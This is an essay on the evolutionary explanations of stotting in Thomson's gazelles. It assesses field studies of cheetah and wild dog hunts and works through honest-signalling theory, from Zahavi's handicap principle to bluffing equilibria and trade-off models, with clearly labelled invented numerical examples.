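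### Signals to the predator

Five explanations give the predator the main part, and they differ in what the predator is supposed to do.

Stotting might startle the predator. Many animals startle an attacker with a sudden display and escape while it hesitates. According to *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses*, however, the startle reflex occurs mostly at close range. Gazelles that stop stotting within 40 metres of a predator are therefore too far away to startle it when they stot.

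A predator might lose track of its target when several gazelles stot at once. Walther described wild dogs that each chased first one gazelle and then another, caught neither, and ended up alone. But a predator that learned to focus on one leaping gazelle would have an easily visible target, so the confusion might not last.

Stotting might provoke a predator into attacking too soon. In 1970 Nicholas Smythe proposed that prey make themselves conspicuous to provoke a chase while the predator is still too far away to win it, an idea called pursuit invitation. Bruce Coblentz argued in 1980 that such signals were improbable in mammals because the individual wouldn't benefit. Provoking an attack does seem strange if the same leap could prevent one.

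In the last two explanations, perception advertisement and quality advertisement, stotting leads the predator to give up. Amotz Zahavi proposed quality advertisement, and Dawkins made it famous in *The Selfish Gene* with a gazelle that in effect advises the predator to chase its neighbour. A separate problem is what would stop a weak gazelle from giving the same signal.

### What each explanation predicts

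Thomson's gazelles have a white patch on the rump, which is the most visible part of a stotting animal from behind. If stotting is a signal, the rump should face whoever the signal is for. The table lists this prediction and four others.

| Explanation | Should a lone gazelle stot? | Where should the rump face? | At what distance from the predator? | At which predators? | At what age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
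| Faster escape | Yes | No preference | Closest range most of all | Any | Any |
| Anti-ambush | Yes | No preference | Before choosing a route, in tall cover | Those that may have hidden companions | Any |
| Alarm | No | Other gazelles | As soon as it sees the predator | Any | Any |
| Group cohesion | Only with a herd in view | Other gazelles | Far enough for the herd to gather | Any | Any |
| Fawn calling its mother | Only with the mother in view | The mother | Any | Any | Fawns only |
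| Startle | Yes | The predator | Very close | Any | Any |
| Confusion | No | The predator | During a chase | Those that chase herds | Any |
| Perception advertisement | Yes | The predator | Far, before an attack | Stalkers | Any |
| Quality advertisement | Yes | The predator | Before or during a chase | Coursers | Mostly fit adults |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. A gazelle might stot automatically whenever it sees a cheetah, even when alone, because its ancestors usually had companions to warn. Stotting alone would therefore weaken the alarm explanation but not rule it out. Similarly, a fawn could stot without checking whether its mother was in sight.

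When a gazelle is running away from a cheetah, the direction of its rump is weak evidence of whom it is signalling to, because the cheetah sees the rump whether or not the gazelle is signalling. This prediction is informative only when the gazelle isn't running directly away, or when the herd and the predator are on different sides of it.

### What Caro saw in the Serengeti

Caro watched Thomson's gazelles during encounters with cheetahs. Lone gazelles sometimes stotted when a cheetah approached, which counts against the simplest forms of the alarm and confusion explanations. Stotting gazelles also turned their white rumps towards the cheetah, as expected if they were signalling to it, though a fleeing gazelle would often do that anyway.

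Cheetahs abandoned hunts more often when the gazelle stotted. Perception advertisement predicts this result, whereas pursuit invitation predicts more chases. Caro concluded that adult gazelles stot to show a cheetah that they have seen it. A cheetah depends on getting close before it sprints, so it loses much of its advantage once its prey is alert.

Sources disagree about how stotting gazelles fared once a cheetah chased them. Science Frontiers, relaying a *New Scientist* report from June 1986, says that nobody had yet seen a predator catch a stotting gazelle. Some later summaries go further, saying that cheetahs are far less likely to kill a gazelle that stots. But Caro's own summary, which *Sacrifice or Betrayal?* quotes, reports no evidence that stotters fared better or worse than other gazelles once a chase had begun.

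These statements can all accurately describe the same small set of chases. Suppose that cheetahs catch three in ten of the gazelles they chase, and that stotting makes no difference. If they chased five stotters, all five would escape by luck about 17 per cent of the time, and with ten chases the figure falls to about 3 per cent. So a record of no captures means little unless cheetahs chased a fair number of stotters, and if they usually gave up instead, there can't have been many chases.

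*Sacrifice or Betrayal?* overstates Caro's result when it says that Caro claimed to disprove all of the eleven explanations except perception advertisement and the fawn's signal to its mother. Caro wrote that there was too little evidence "to support or refute" four others: startle, group cohesion, alarm and the idea that prey signal their health, which is another name for quality advertisement. So in 1986 Caro had shown that the cheetah data gave no good reason to think that gazelles advertise their quality, but had not ruled it out.

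I would expect startle to be the weakest of the four, given the distances.

Testing the other three requires different evidence, such as a comparison of stotting in herds of relatives and herds of non-relatives, or a record of which individuals stot most.

### Would the cheetah have given up anyway?

Caro also found that gazelles normally stotted when a predator was unlikely to catch them, which makes the abandoned hunts much harder to interpret. A cheetah that is too far away has good reason to give up no matter what the gazelle does. If gazelles stot mainly at distant cheetahs, hunts with stotting will be abandoned more often even if cheetahs ignore the stotting.

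An invented example shows how large the effect could be. It has 100 encounters at long range and 100 at short range. Cheetahs give up in 80 per cent of the long-range encounters and 20 per cent of the short-range ones, whether or not the gazelle stots. Gazelles stot in half of the long-range encounters and a tenth of the short-range ones. Cheetahs therefore abandon 42 of the 60 encounters with stotting (70 per cent), but only 58 of the 140 without it (41 per cent). Anyone who compared the two totals would conclude that stotting deters cheetahs.

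The remedy is to compare gazelles that stot with gazelles that don't at the same distance from the cheetah, in similar cover and at the same stage of the hunt. But the gazelles that stot may be the ones that noticed the cheetah early. A gazelle that has noticed a cheetah raises its neck, points its ears forward and tenses its muscles, and it may snort. The cheetah could be responding to any of these signs instead of the stotting. A fair test would compare gazelles that stot with gazelles that don't but are just as visibly alert.

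The main reason to doubt perception advertisement is that a gazelle running away has plainly seen something, so it isn't obvious what stotting adds. One reply is that a leap is easier to see at a distance than a pair of ears. Another is that the cheetah needs to know which gazelles have seen it. According to Walther, a gazelle in a large herd may graze with its head down for up to a quarter of an hour, so a cheetah that one gazelle has spotted might still surprise another. A gazelle that makes it obvious that it is alert could then benefit even if the hunt continues.

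Even a small benefit could favour stotting if its drawbacks are minor. Suppose that a cheetah attacks half of the gazelles that don't stot and 40 per cent of those that do, and that one attack in ten on a non-stotter succeeds. A non-stotter's risk of death is then 5 per cent. A stotter's risk is lower as long as the time it loses by stotting keeps the success rate of an attack below 12.5 per cent, because 40 per cent of 12.5 per cent is also 5 per cent. Caro found that stotting wasted negligible time in slow flights, which suggests that gazelles could easily meet this condition at a distance. This finding doesn't cover gazelles running flat out, and stotting may have drawbacks besides lost time. *The Adaptive Significance of Tail‐Flagging*, for example, describes stotting as using a lot of energy.

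### People and plywood as predators

Most of the stotting that Caro recorded was at a cheetah or at Caro, but this doesn't show that gazelles stot most readily at cheetahs, because an observer who spends the day near cheetahs will see many gazelles reacting to them. The observer has to compare the proportion of encounters with each predator that lead to stotting, which means also counting the encounters without it. In later observations in the Serengeti, gazelles were far more likely to stot at wild dogs than at cheetahs. This is hard to explain as perception advertisement, since wild dogs don't rely on surprise.

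The counting is easier when a person approaches the animals on foot, because the same person can approach each species in the same way and record every approach, including those that produce no display. Caro used this method in a comparison, published in 1994, of six African bovids, the family that includes antelopes and cattle. But nobody knows what kind of predator a gazelle takes a person to be. People have hunted both by stalking and by running animals down, so stotting at a biologist favours neither perception advertisement nor quality advertisement.

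In *Reactive anti-predator behavioral strategy shaped by predator characteristics*, Palmer and Packer (2021) varied the predator shown to herds of impala, wildebeest and zebra in South Africa. They printed life-size photographs of lions, cheetahs, spotted hyenas and wild dogs on plywood, mounted them on a trolley and pulled them past the herds on a rope. Pictures of an impala and a Thomson's gazelle served as harmless controls. Each model emerged from cover and passed the herd at a walking pace while a camera filmed the animals' reactions. The team ran 365 trials, and an observer scored three animals from each video.

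Palmer and Packer expected prey to use stotting and other displays of fitness against coursers, and warnings and vigilance against stalkers. They analysed stotting only in impala, and the type of predator made no detectable difference to whether the impala stotted. The impala did treat the models differently in other ways, watching the stalkers for longer and calling more often at predators that prefer to hunt impala.

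This counts a little against any explanation that ties stotting to one style of hunting, at least in impala. But the plywood models moved steadily sideways and never crouched, stared or changed direction, and Palmer and Packer acknowledge that the prey may not have thought the models were hunting. The models also did not imitate a predator choosing which animal to chase or already chasing one, which is when quality advertisement is supposed to work.

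Brown hares provide a clearer case of perception advertisement. A hare often stands upright when a fox approaches. It does so in vegetation of every height, so it probably isn't trying to see over the plants, and it was alone on 42 per cent of the recorded occasions, so it probably isn't warning other hares. Hares didn't stand for approaching dogs, which can run them down without surprising them. Nor did they stand when a fox approached from nearby cover, though only five such cases were recorded. The gazelle data lack a comparable difference between predators that need surprise and those that don't.

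Gazelles may have another way of showing a stalker that they have seen it. Fitzgibbon (1994) found that Thomson's gazelles that notice a cheetah or a lion often approach and follow it, but rarely approach coursers. Following a cheetah could help the gazelles keep track of it and alert others nearby, and would also make it clear to the cheetah that they had noticed it. If following is enough to show this, perception advertisement has to explain why gazelles sometimes stot as well.

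## Does stotting tell a predator which gazelle to avoid?

When a pack of African wild dogs approaches a herd, it has to choose which animal to chase. If stotting advertises quality, it should influence wild dogs more than any other predator.

In 1988, Clare FitzGibbon and John Fanshawe published a study of when Thomson's gazelles stot and what happened to them when wild dogs hunted them. Biologists who call stotting an honest signal of quality usually cite its results.

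### What happened when wild dogs hunted

Gazelles were far more likely to stot at coursing predators such as wild dogs than at stalking predators such as cheetahs. Dogs selected gazelles that stotted at lower rates than the ones they passed over. Chased gazelles that outran the dogs were more likely to have stotted, and stotted for longer, than those the dogs killed. In the dry season, when gazelles were probably in poor condition, they were less likely to stot at dogs and did so at lower rates. *Sacrifice or Betrayal?* quotes FitzGibbon and Fanshawe's suggestion that stotting could be an "honest signal of a gazelle's ability to outrun predators".

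The difference between dogs and cheetahs counts against perception advertisement, because dogs don't rely on surprise. FitzGibbon (1994) adds in *The costs and benefits of predator inspection behaviour in Thomson's gazelles* that a wild dog pack's chance of success doesn't depend on how far away the prey is when the chase starts.

But dogs and cheetahs differ in more than their need for surprise. Dogs hunt in packs and chase herds, so gazelles should also stot more at dogs if stotting confuses predators. Dogs also give gazelles more time to stot, whereas a cheetah often starts its rush from close by, where gazelles don't stot. Gazelles may therefore stot less at cheetahs because they have fewer chances to. To rule this out, an observer would have to compare encounters in which the gazelle noticed the predator at the same distance.

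The dogs' choice of target is closer to what quality advertisement predicts. It counts against the idea that stotting makes a gazelle an easy target, at least for dogs. We also wouldn't expect it if stotting only warned the herd or kept it together, because then a gazelle's own stotting needn't affect whether dogs chose it. However, dogs may pick the nearest gazelle, which then stops stotting because they are so close. In that case, the dogs' choice would have caused its low rate of stotting. The comparison is only informative if the observer measures stotting before the dogs choose, among gazelles at similar distances.

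Survival during a chase has a similar problem, because a gazelle that escapes may have had more time to stot. Measuring stotting as a share of the chase would only partly help, since a fatal chase ends with the dogs right behind the gazelle, where it wouldn't stot anyway. Even if gazelles that stot more are harder to catch, that only shows that stotting contains information about quality, not that dogs use it. Stotting has not yet deterred the dogs from a gazelle they are already chasing.

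The seasonal difference is useful evidence because, if stotting advertises quality, gazelles in poor condition should stot less. But FitzGibbon and Fanshawe inferred the gazelles' condition from the season, and the dry season also changes the height of the grass, the hardness of the ground and where the herds gather, any of which might affect stotting. The seasonal comparison also doesn't show whether weaker gazelles stot less than stronger ones in the same herd, which is the difference that matters to dogs choosing their prey.

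### What else the dogs could be judging

Even if all of these results are accurate and fitter gazelles do stot more, dogs could still be ignoring the stotting. A fit gazelle probably also runs faster, holds itself differently and turns more sharply, and dogs could choose their target by any of these.

If faster gazelles stot more, dogs that avoid gazelles only for their speed will appear to be responding to stotting. Let *s* be a gazelle's stotting rate and *v* its running speed, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. Suppose dogs' tendency to avoid a gazelle is *αs* + *βv*. An observer who records only stotting will find that avoidance rises by *α* + *ρβ* for each standard deviation of *s*. If dogs ignore stotting, *α* is zero, but the observer still finds an effect of *ρβ*. For example, if *ρ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, stotting will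 appear to have an effect of 0.3.

If an observer could also record the speed of every gazelle in a fleeing herd, they could compare gazelles that ran equally fast but stotted at different rates. Even then, the dogs might still be choosing by posture, injuries or something else that people don't notice.

Wild dogs seem to choose gazelles by something related to condition. In the Serengeti, the gazelles they killed were in worse body condition than those killed by cheetahs. This makes it more plausible that a signal of quality would interest them, but the same difference would appear if they just chased whichever gazelle was running badly.

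*Sacrifice or Betrayal?* therefore goes too far in saying that FitzGibbon and Fanshawe proved that stotting is an honest signal which predators take into account. They wrote only that it could be one.

### Coyne's objection

On his website Why Evolution Is True, Jerry Coyne called the data "scanty" and the results barely statistically significant, though he acknowledged that such fieldwork is very hard. He found no explanation for stotting highly convincing, but he thought perception advertisement was the most credible.

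Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. A result that barely meets this threshold is weak evidence, especially if the researchers made several comparisons. With four independent comparisons and no real effects, at least one would meet it about 19 per cent of the time.

On the other hand, all four of FitzGibbon and Fanshawe's results went in the direction that quality advertisement predicts. If the results were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, this would happen by chance one time in 16. The true probability is probably higher, because results from the same hunts aren't independent and a bias such as distance could push several of them the same way.

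Coyne's objection concerned which gazelles died, so it has less force against the difference between dogs and cheetahs. He described two results, that dogs were less likely to kill when more of the group they were chasing stotted, and that individuals that stotted for more of the pursuit were less likely to die. He also took the study to support perception advertisement and confusion. Confusion might explain the group result, although a group with many stotting members might also just be fit. It is harder to see how perception advertisement would explain that result, because the dogs were already chasing gazelles that had plainly seen them.

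One reader replied to Coyne that behavioural ecologists do find honest advertisement convincing, and that tests have falsified the other hypotheses, at least for Thomson's gazelles. Some of these do fail on other grounds, including the idea that stotting speeds escape and, for adults, the idea that it is a fawn's signal to its mother. But "falsified" is too strong for the alarm, group cohesion and startle hypotheses, which Caro had left open.

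In *Pursuit-deterrence revisited* (1995), Caro complained that biologists usually infer that a signal deters pursuit by ruling out competing hypotheses, when they should test the signal hypothesis directly. Elimination can mislead if the true explanation was never on the list. One explanation that is easy to overlook is that vigorous gazelles stot more when excited, and that selection never favoured stotting for its effect on dogs. The difference in how gazelles respond to dogs and cheetahs counts somewhat against this by-product explanation, although dogs may simply excite them more.

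Another objection in Caro's paper is that researchers seldom see natural attacks and rarely separate signals that the prey has seen the predator from signals that also reveal the prey's condition. FitzGibbon and Fanshawe did better than most because they watched real hunts and tested several direct predictions of quality advertisement. Coyne is right that this evidence is thin, but it supports the hypothesis directly, which ruling out other explanations cannot do.

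### Could one leap carry two messages?

Caro concluded that adult gazelles stot to show a cheetah that they have seen it, and FitzGibbon and Fanshawe thought that gazelles stot to show wild dogs that they are fit. Both could be right, because a high leap reveals that a gazelle is both alert and fit. Its alertness is more useful for a cheetah to know about, while a wild dog has more use for knowing its fitness.

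Other animals seem to use one trait for two purposes. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* gives the example of the cinnabar moth caterpillar, whose orange and black stripes camouflage it from far away and warn of its toxicity close up. Deer that raise and flag their tails are a closer parallel to stotting gazelles. Deer that flag flee faster than those that don't, which suggests quality advertisement, but a comparison across species linked flagging to stalking predators, which suggests perception advertisement.

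An explanation with two messages can fit almost any result, so it needs predictions of its own. If cheetahs care only whether a gazelle has seen them, they should respond to whether it stots, but much less to how fast or how long it does so. Gazelles in poor condition should also stot at cheetahs about as readily as fit ones do, so the dry-season decline should appear with dogs and not with cheetahs. Caro found that stotting made no detectable difference once a cheetah gave chase, which is consistent with this explanation, although there may have been too few chases to reveal a difference.

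FitzGibbon's 1994 study shows that gazelles adjust other behaviour to a predator's hunting style. Between March 1985 and April 1987 she recorded whether groups that noticed a predator approached and followed it, which biologists call predator inspection. At least one gazelle approached in 52 per cent of the 173 groups that detected cheetahs and 39 per cent of the 52 that detected lions. The figures were much lower for coursers, at 3 per cent of the 176 groups that detected wild dogs and none of the 38 that detected spotted hyenas.

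Danger alone doesn't explain this pattern. FitzGibbon judged that by day cheetahs posed the greatest risk to gazelles, followed by wild dogs, hyenas and lions, yet gazelles approached lions far more often than dogs. Rarity doesn't explain it either, since hyenas were the most common predator and dogs the rarest. Gazelles mostly inspect stalkers and mostly stot at coursers, which makes it more believable that hunting style explains both behaviours.

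Inspection also seems to affect cheetahs. They walked an average of 483 metres between rests when gazelles followed them and 199 metres when gazelles didn't. A cheetah that walks further has more chance of picking up followers, so FitzGibbon counted a move as followed only if gazelles began following within the first five minutes. After a failed hunt, cheetahs went 1.86 kilometres before trying again if gazelles had inspected them, compared with 0.85 kilometres otherwise. They probably went further because nearly every gazelle nearby now knew about them. Ten minutes after the first gazelle noticed a cheetah, 99 per cent of those within a kilometre had detected it if a group was following it, compared with 83 per cent if the gazelles only stared.

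FitzGibbon thought that showing a cheetah it had been seen was a side benefit of inspection and unlikely to be its main function. Gazelles followed cheetahs for 14 minutes on average and sometimes for 72, though a snort would probably have been enough to show a cheetah it had been seen. The same argument somewhat weakens the idea that gazelles stot to show a predator they have seen it.

She also estimated the risk of being killed while inspecting a cheetah at about 1 in 5,000 approaches for adults and 1 in 417 for half-grown and adolescent gazelles. Cheetahs killed no gazelles of these ages in the groups that only watched. But the estimates rest on the deaths of one adult and two younger animals in two years of fieldwork. If approaching made no difference to the risk, there would still be about a 32 per cent chance that the adult death occurred among the gazelles that approached, and about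 a 21 per cent chance that both younger deaths did. Coyne saw the same difficulty in the stotting data, which also had very few deaths to compare.

Natural encounters were scarce, so Palmer and Packer used their plywood predators. Zebras fled more often and sooner from models of coursers than from models of stalkers, so a predator's hunting style can affect how prey respond even to a photograph. Impala stotting showed no such difference, but that result is harder to interpret. Palmer and Packer tested about 30 impala herds with each type of model, but they counted leaps as stotting only during flight, so impala that didn't flee couldn't be recorded as stotting.

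Hunting style can also vary within a species. In northern Botswana, GPS and motion sensors on a pack of six wild dogs recorded 1,119 high-speed chases, most of them short and unsuccessful. Stamina matters less in a short chase than in a long pursuit across open plains. If stotting specifically advertises stamina, prey should stot less where dogs hunt this way.

### The experiment nobody has done

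To test this directly, researchers would have to change how much a gazelle stots without changing its condition, then see whether wild dogs avoid it. No one has published such an experiment, and it would be hard to do. Researchers can't make a wild gazelle stot on request. Tiring it, drugging it or hanging weights on it would also alter its speed and posture, so the dogs might be responding to those changes rather than to the stotting. Deliberately exposing gazelles to wild dogs would also raise ethical objections.

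An artificial gazelle would avoid some of this. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* suggests testing lizards' tail displays by showing predators a mechanical lizard that waves its tail by different amounts. A similar test for stotting would use two model gazelles of the same size, moving at the same speed, with one stotting more often than the other. If dogs reliably went for the one that stotted less, speed and condition couldn't be the reason. But a machine that bounds across rough ground like a gazelle would be hard to build. If the dogs showed no preference, they might just not have taken the models for real gazelles. Showing captive dogs animated films of gazelles would be easier, but a dog that turns towards a screen isn't committing itself to a chase.

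Research since 2020 has tested parts of the problem more directly. Palmer and Packer controlled which predator the prey saw, but not whether the impala stotted. *The Adaptive Significance of Tail‐Flagging* (2025) examines the prey's condition in European rabbits, which show a white tail as they flee. If tail-flagging advertises quality, faster rabbits should flag more, and rabbits with myxomatosis, a disease that impairs their running, should flag less. Running speed and disease are better measures of quality than the season. But because the disease also affects running, a predator that spared the rabbits that flagged could still be judging them by how they ran.

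## What would keep a gazelle from bluffing?

Wild dogs tend to chase the gazelles that stot least, so a slow gazelle would seem to benefit from stotting as much as it can. Anyone who explains stotting as an advertisement of quality has to say why slow gazelles don't do this.

Suppose that any gazelle can stot, that stotting has no drawbacks, and that predators leave stotting gazelles alone. Slow gazelles then gain more from stotting than fast ones, because they would probably die in a chase. Selection spreads the habit until nearly the whole herd stots. By then a stotting gazelle is no more likely to be fast than one picked at random, and a predator that ignores stotting eats better than one that is still deterred by it. Once predators ignore stotting, it no longer protects gazelles, and even a small drawback would be enough for selection to remove it.

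### Handicaps and Grafen's condition

Amotz Zahavi proposed an answer in 1975 for signals used in choosing mates. He saw a peacock's train as a test that makes survival harder, so a peahen can trust that a male who survives with a long one is good in other ways. Zahavi called such traits handicaps. He later extended this "handicap principle" to all signals, including those between species, and argued that signals are reliable because they are wasteful.

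The idea met a lot of resistance, which Penn and Számadó (2019) describe in *The Handicap Principle*. Richard Dawkins objected that by this logic males should evolve to have one leg and one eye. John Maynard Smith doubted that a female who chose a handicapped male would benefit overall, since her sons would inherit the handicap along with the good qualities, and the first mathematical models supported him. His objection doesn't apply to gazelles, because a wild dog's pups inherit nothing from the gazelle it spares.

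In 1977 Zahavi added the separate idea that animals adjust their signals to their condition because the same signal harms a weak animal more than a strong one. Alan Grafen built a model of this kind in 1990, and it persuaded many of the sceptics, including Dawkins and Maynard Smith. In Grafen's model, each *extra* bit of signalling must harm a weak animal more than a strong one.

In one version of the model, a male's fitness is *p^r* × *q^a*, where *p^r* is his mating success and *q^a* is his survival. *q* is his true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, *p* is the quality females infer, *r* is how strongly their opinion affects his mating success, and *a* is how much he advertises. Each extra unit of advertising therefore multiplies his survival by *q*. If one more unit raised any male's mating success by 60 per cent, a male with a *q* of 0.7 would gain, because his fitness would be multiplied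 by 1.6 × 0.7, or 1.12. A male with a *q* of 0.5 would lose, because his fitness would be multiplied by 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8. The better male therefore advertises more, and females can judge quality from advertising.

The economist Michael Spence had already used nearly the same reasoning about job applicants. A degree can be evidence of ability to an employer, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one.

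Nadav Nur and Oren Hasson applied Zahavi's second idea to stotting in the 1980s. They conceded that they didn't know how widely their model held, because nobody had measured how well stotting deters predators.

### Signals that a weak animal cannot give

Bluffing is also impossible if a weak animal physically can't produce the signal. Biologists call such a signal an index. The usual example is the roar of a red deer stag, which may reveal his size because the sound depends on the length of his vocal tract.

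In *Animal Signals* (2003), Maynard Smith and David Harper found it hard to see how stotting could be a handicap. They thought it might still be an honest signal, either of fitness or of having seen the predator. Caro found that stotting wastes almost no time in slow flights, which supports their doubt, at least for gazelles that stot at a distance.

Perception advertisement, in which a gazelle signals that it has seen the predator, is less open to bluffing. A gazelle that hasn't noticed a cheetah can't time its leaps to the cheetah's approach or turn its rump toward it. Stotting all day in case a cheetah was watching would leave the gazelle little time to eat.

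When a signal advertises quality, it is difficult to tell whether an animal can't give it or could but would lose by doing so. Nur and Hasson argued that weak stags can roar, but that roaring would do them more harm than good. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, doubt that anyone can separate the two possibilities in practice. They add that a physical limit only explains why a weak animal can't cheat today, and doesn't explain why selection hasn't removed the limit.

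Gazelles stotted less in the dry season, when they were probably in poor condition, but they didn't stop. This rules out the simplest kind of index, in which only gazelles in good condition can stot at all. If stotting is an index, the informative part must be something like the rate or height of the leaps.

### A predator, a fast gazelle and a slow one

This example uses invented numbers to show how bluffing could settle at a steady level. A meal adds 10 to the predator's payoff, and a chase subtracts 3. The table gives the chance that a chase ends in a catch.

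| Gazelle | If it doesn't stot | If it stots |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Slow | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Stotting wastes a little of a fast gazelle's lead and much more of a slow one's. The predator always chases gazelles that don't stot, and it chases those that do with probability *q* (from here on, *q* does not stand for quality).

A slow gazelle dies with probability 0.50 if it doesn't stot and 0.80*q* if it does, where *q* is the probability that the predator chases a stotting gazelle, so bluffing gains it nothing if *q* is above 0.625. A fast gazelle dies with probability 0.10 if it doesn't stot and 0.12*q* if it does, so it gains by stotting if *q* is below about 0.83. If *q* were, say, 0.70, only fast gazelles would gain by stotting and the signal would be completely honest.

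But the predator has no reason to keep chasing them. If every stotting gazelle is fast, the predator gains an average of 0.12 × 10, or 1.2, from a chase and loses 3 by making it. Predators that leave stotting gazelles alone do better, so *q* falls. Once it is below 0.625, slow gazelles gain by stotting, so bluffing spreads.

Let *s* be the share of stotting gazelles that are slow. Chasing one is then worth

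10 × [0.80*s* + 0.12(1 − *s*)] − 3 = 6.8*s* − 1.8,

which is zero when *s* is about 0.26. With fewer bluffers than that, chasing doesn't pay, *q* drops and bluffing increases. With more, chasing pays, *q* rises and bluffing declines. The only point at which neither side can do better by changing is where *q* is 0.625 and about 26 per cent of stotting gazelles are slow. Real populations might swing around this point without settling on it. It also exists only if slow gazelles make up more than 26 per cent of the herd, since otherwise they could all bluff and chasing a stotting gazelle still wouldn't pay.

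Stotting remains informative at this equilibrium. If half the herd is slow, 26 per cent of the gazelles that stot are slow. Every gazelle that doesn't stot is slow, and chasing one is worth 2 to the predator. Fast gazelles benefit too, because their risk falls from 0.10 to 0.075. Slow gazelles are no better off than if they had never bluffed.

Stotting is far more dangerous for slow gazelles than for fast ones in this example, yet a quarter of the signals are false because the extra danger arises only if the predator gives chase. For the signal to be completely honest without any chases, the leaping itself would have to add at least 0.50 to a slow gazelle's risk of death and less than 0.10 to a fast one's. That seems a large effect for a few jumps. The added risk for slow gazelles has to be so large because the slowest gain the most from being believed. Among begging chicks, by contrast,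 the hungriest gains the most from a meal, which helps to keep begging honest.

The difficulty disappears if slow gazelles can't stot. Every stotting gazelle is then fast, a predator that chases one loses 1.8 on average, and the signal stays honest when *q* is zero.

### Checking only some of the time

Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, had argued that bluffing of this sort should be common. (This is Marian Stamp Dawkins, not the author of *The Selfish Gene*.) They thought that Zahavi and Grafen had overlooked the time and effort it takes to *receive* an honest signal. A stag can find out how hard a rival can roar only by roaring at full rate himself, and both may end up exhausted. A female who judges males by how long they display has to spend that time watching. When full assessment takes a lot of time or effort and the extra information isn't worth much,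 receivers do better to use a less reliable sign that is easier to assess.

Cheats can then exploit the easily read sign. Receivers limit this by probing, which means occasionally taking on the effort or risk of a full assessment and exposing some of the cheats. Probing is most worthwhile when cheats are common, so cheats do best when they are rare. A bird that has tasted a foul yellow-and-black insect avoids others that look like it. This protects harmless mimics, but only while there are enough foul insects to make another taste risky. Cheating also happens within species. Newly moulted mantis shrimps are soft and vulnerable, yet they often drive off intruders by threatening them. If cheats take over, receivers stop using the signal.

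In the gazelle example, the predator probes a stotting gazelle by chasing it, and loses 3 by doing so. If it lost 2, only about 12 per cent of stotting gazelles would be bluffing at equilibrium, and if it lost 4, about 41 per cent would. This agrees with Dawkins and Guilford, who expected more cheating where checking brings a large loss. The chance of a chase stays at 0.625 in all three cases, because it depends only on the slow gazelle's risks.

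The example fits their argument less well on how often receivers check. They had occasional probing in mind, but this predator chases more than half of the gazelles that stot. A slow gazelle that doesn't stot already has a 0.50 chance of dying, so even if every bluffer they chased died, predators would have to chase at least half of all stotting gazelles to remove the advantage of bluffing. Rare checks would be enough only if bluffing had some other drawback.

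### Is it the cost that keeps a signal honest?

Penn and Számadó want biologists to abandon the handicap principle. They argue that selection can favour a costly signal only when the signaller gains more than it loses, which makes the signal an investment rather than a waste. They think Grafen's model supports the idea Zahavi proposed in 1977 rather than the handicap principle, and that Grafen misdescribed the result by writing that "The signal is selected because it reduces the fitness of its bearer". In that model, a weak male is deterred by the loss he would suffer if he advertised more, regardless of how much honest males lose by signalling.

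A change to the gazelle example shows the difference. Suppose that stotting makes slow gazelles stumble, which adds 0.55 to their risk of death, while fast gazelles land safely and face no added risk. Slow gazelles will then not bluff, even if predators never chase a gazelle that stots. Only fast gazelles stot, so the signal is perfectly honest even though giving it does not raise their risk of death.

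Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a general version of this. A signaller asks for an amount *z* of something that the receiver controls, such as food. Its fitness is *B* + *T*, where *B* is the benefit of getting *z* and *T* is the effect of asking for it. Let *ẑ* be the amount the receiver would give if it knew the signaller's true quality. The signal is honest and stable if the signaller's fitness also peaks at *ẑ*, which requires

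*B*′ + *T*′ = 0 and *B*″ + *T*″ < 0 at *ẑ*.

These conditions restrict the slope and curvature of *T* around *ẑ*, but not its height there, which is the cost to an honest signaller. Moving a whole curve up or down doesn't shift its peak sideways. An honest signal can therefore be costly, cost-free or even beneficial in its own right. All three are still possible when survival and reproduction multiply, as they do in Grafen's model, though the algebra is messier. Honest signals were always costly in his model because he also assumed that costs always rise with the strength of the signal and that the worst males don't signal and bear no cost.

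The critics prefer an explanation based on trade-offs, in which an animal can't have more of one thing without having less of another. They argue that a signal is honest when the trade-off is worse for weak animals than for strong ones. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested this with people playing a laboratory game. Players were honest whenever the trade-off depended on their condition, whether the honest signal was costly, free or profitable. This is good evidence that the logic works for people who can see what they stand to gain and lose, but it is only indirectly relevant to gazelles.

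Grafen had given up part of the original claim before these criticisms appeared. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) accept that an honest signal can reduce an animal's fitness by almost nothing if faking it would reduce fitness enough. They reserve "handicap" for signals at the end of the range where the fitness loss is large. Their model starts with a trait that is already larger in better animals for reasons unrelated to signalling. If the best size for the trait rises steeply with quality, a weak animal would have to go far beyond its own best size to pass as a strong one, so strong animals barely need to exaggerate. A gentler rise makes faking less harmful, and strong animals then have to exaggerate a great deal to stand out. In the model, doubling the slope halves the exaggeration in the best animals.

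This model is about mate choice, though Biernaskie and colleagues expect it to apply more widely. For gazelles, it suggests comparing the leaps they make in play with those they make at predators. If fit gazelles leap much higher than unfit ones in play, they should add little height when a predator is watching.

Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, drop the handicap metaphor but still assume that signaling takes resources away from survival. Because fitness is mating success multiplied by survival, an animal does badly if it puts nearly all its resources into one of them. Animals with more resources therefore put more into both, so the size of the signal reflects quality.

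Both sides now agree that the disadvantage a faker would suffer can keep a signal honest, so part of the remaining argument is about whether to call this a handicap. The critics seem right about the principle as Zahavi stated it, because a signal doesn't have to be wasteful to be reliable. Meeting Grafen's condition is still one of several ways to keep a signal honest. Caro's evidence that stotting puts a gazelle at little disadvantage therefore counts against a handicap in Zahavi's sense, but not against an honest signal of quality.

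### What a model can establish

A model can show that an explanation's assumptions lead to the result. This matters because verbal arguments about signals have often gone wrong. The first version of Zahavi's argument sounded plausible to some biologists but failed when others worked it through, and many then thought Grafen's model proved more than it did. The gazelle example also shows that a signal can survive regular bluffing.

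Kane and Zollman (2015) point out in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* that the standard handicap models show the principle is plausible in theory, but not that it holds in nature. Számadó and colleagues add that a model of an honest equilibrium can't show that evolution will reach it, because a population may settle at a partly dishonest one.

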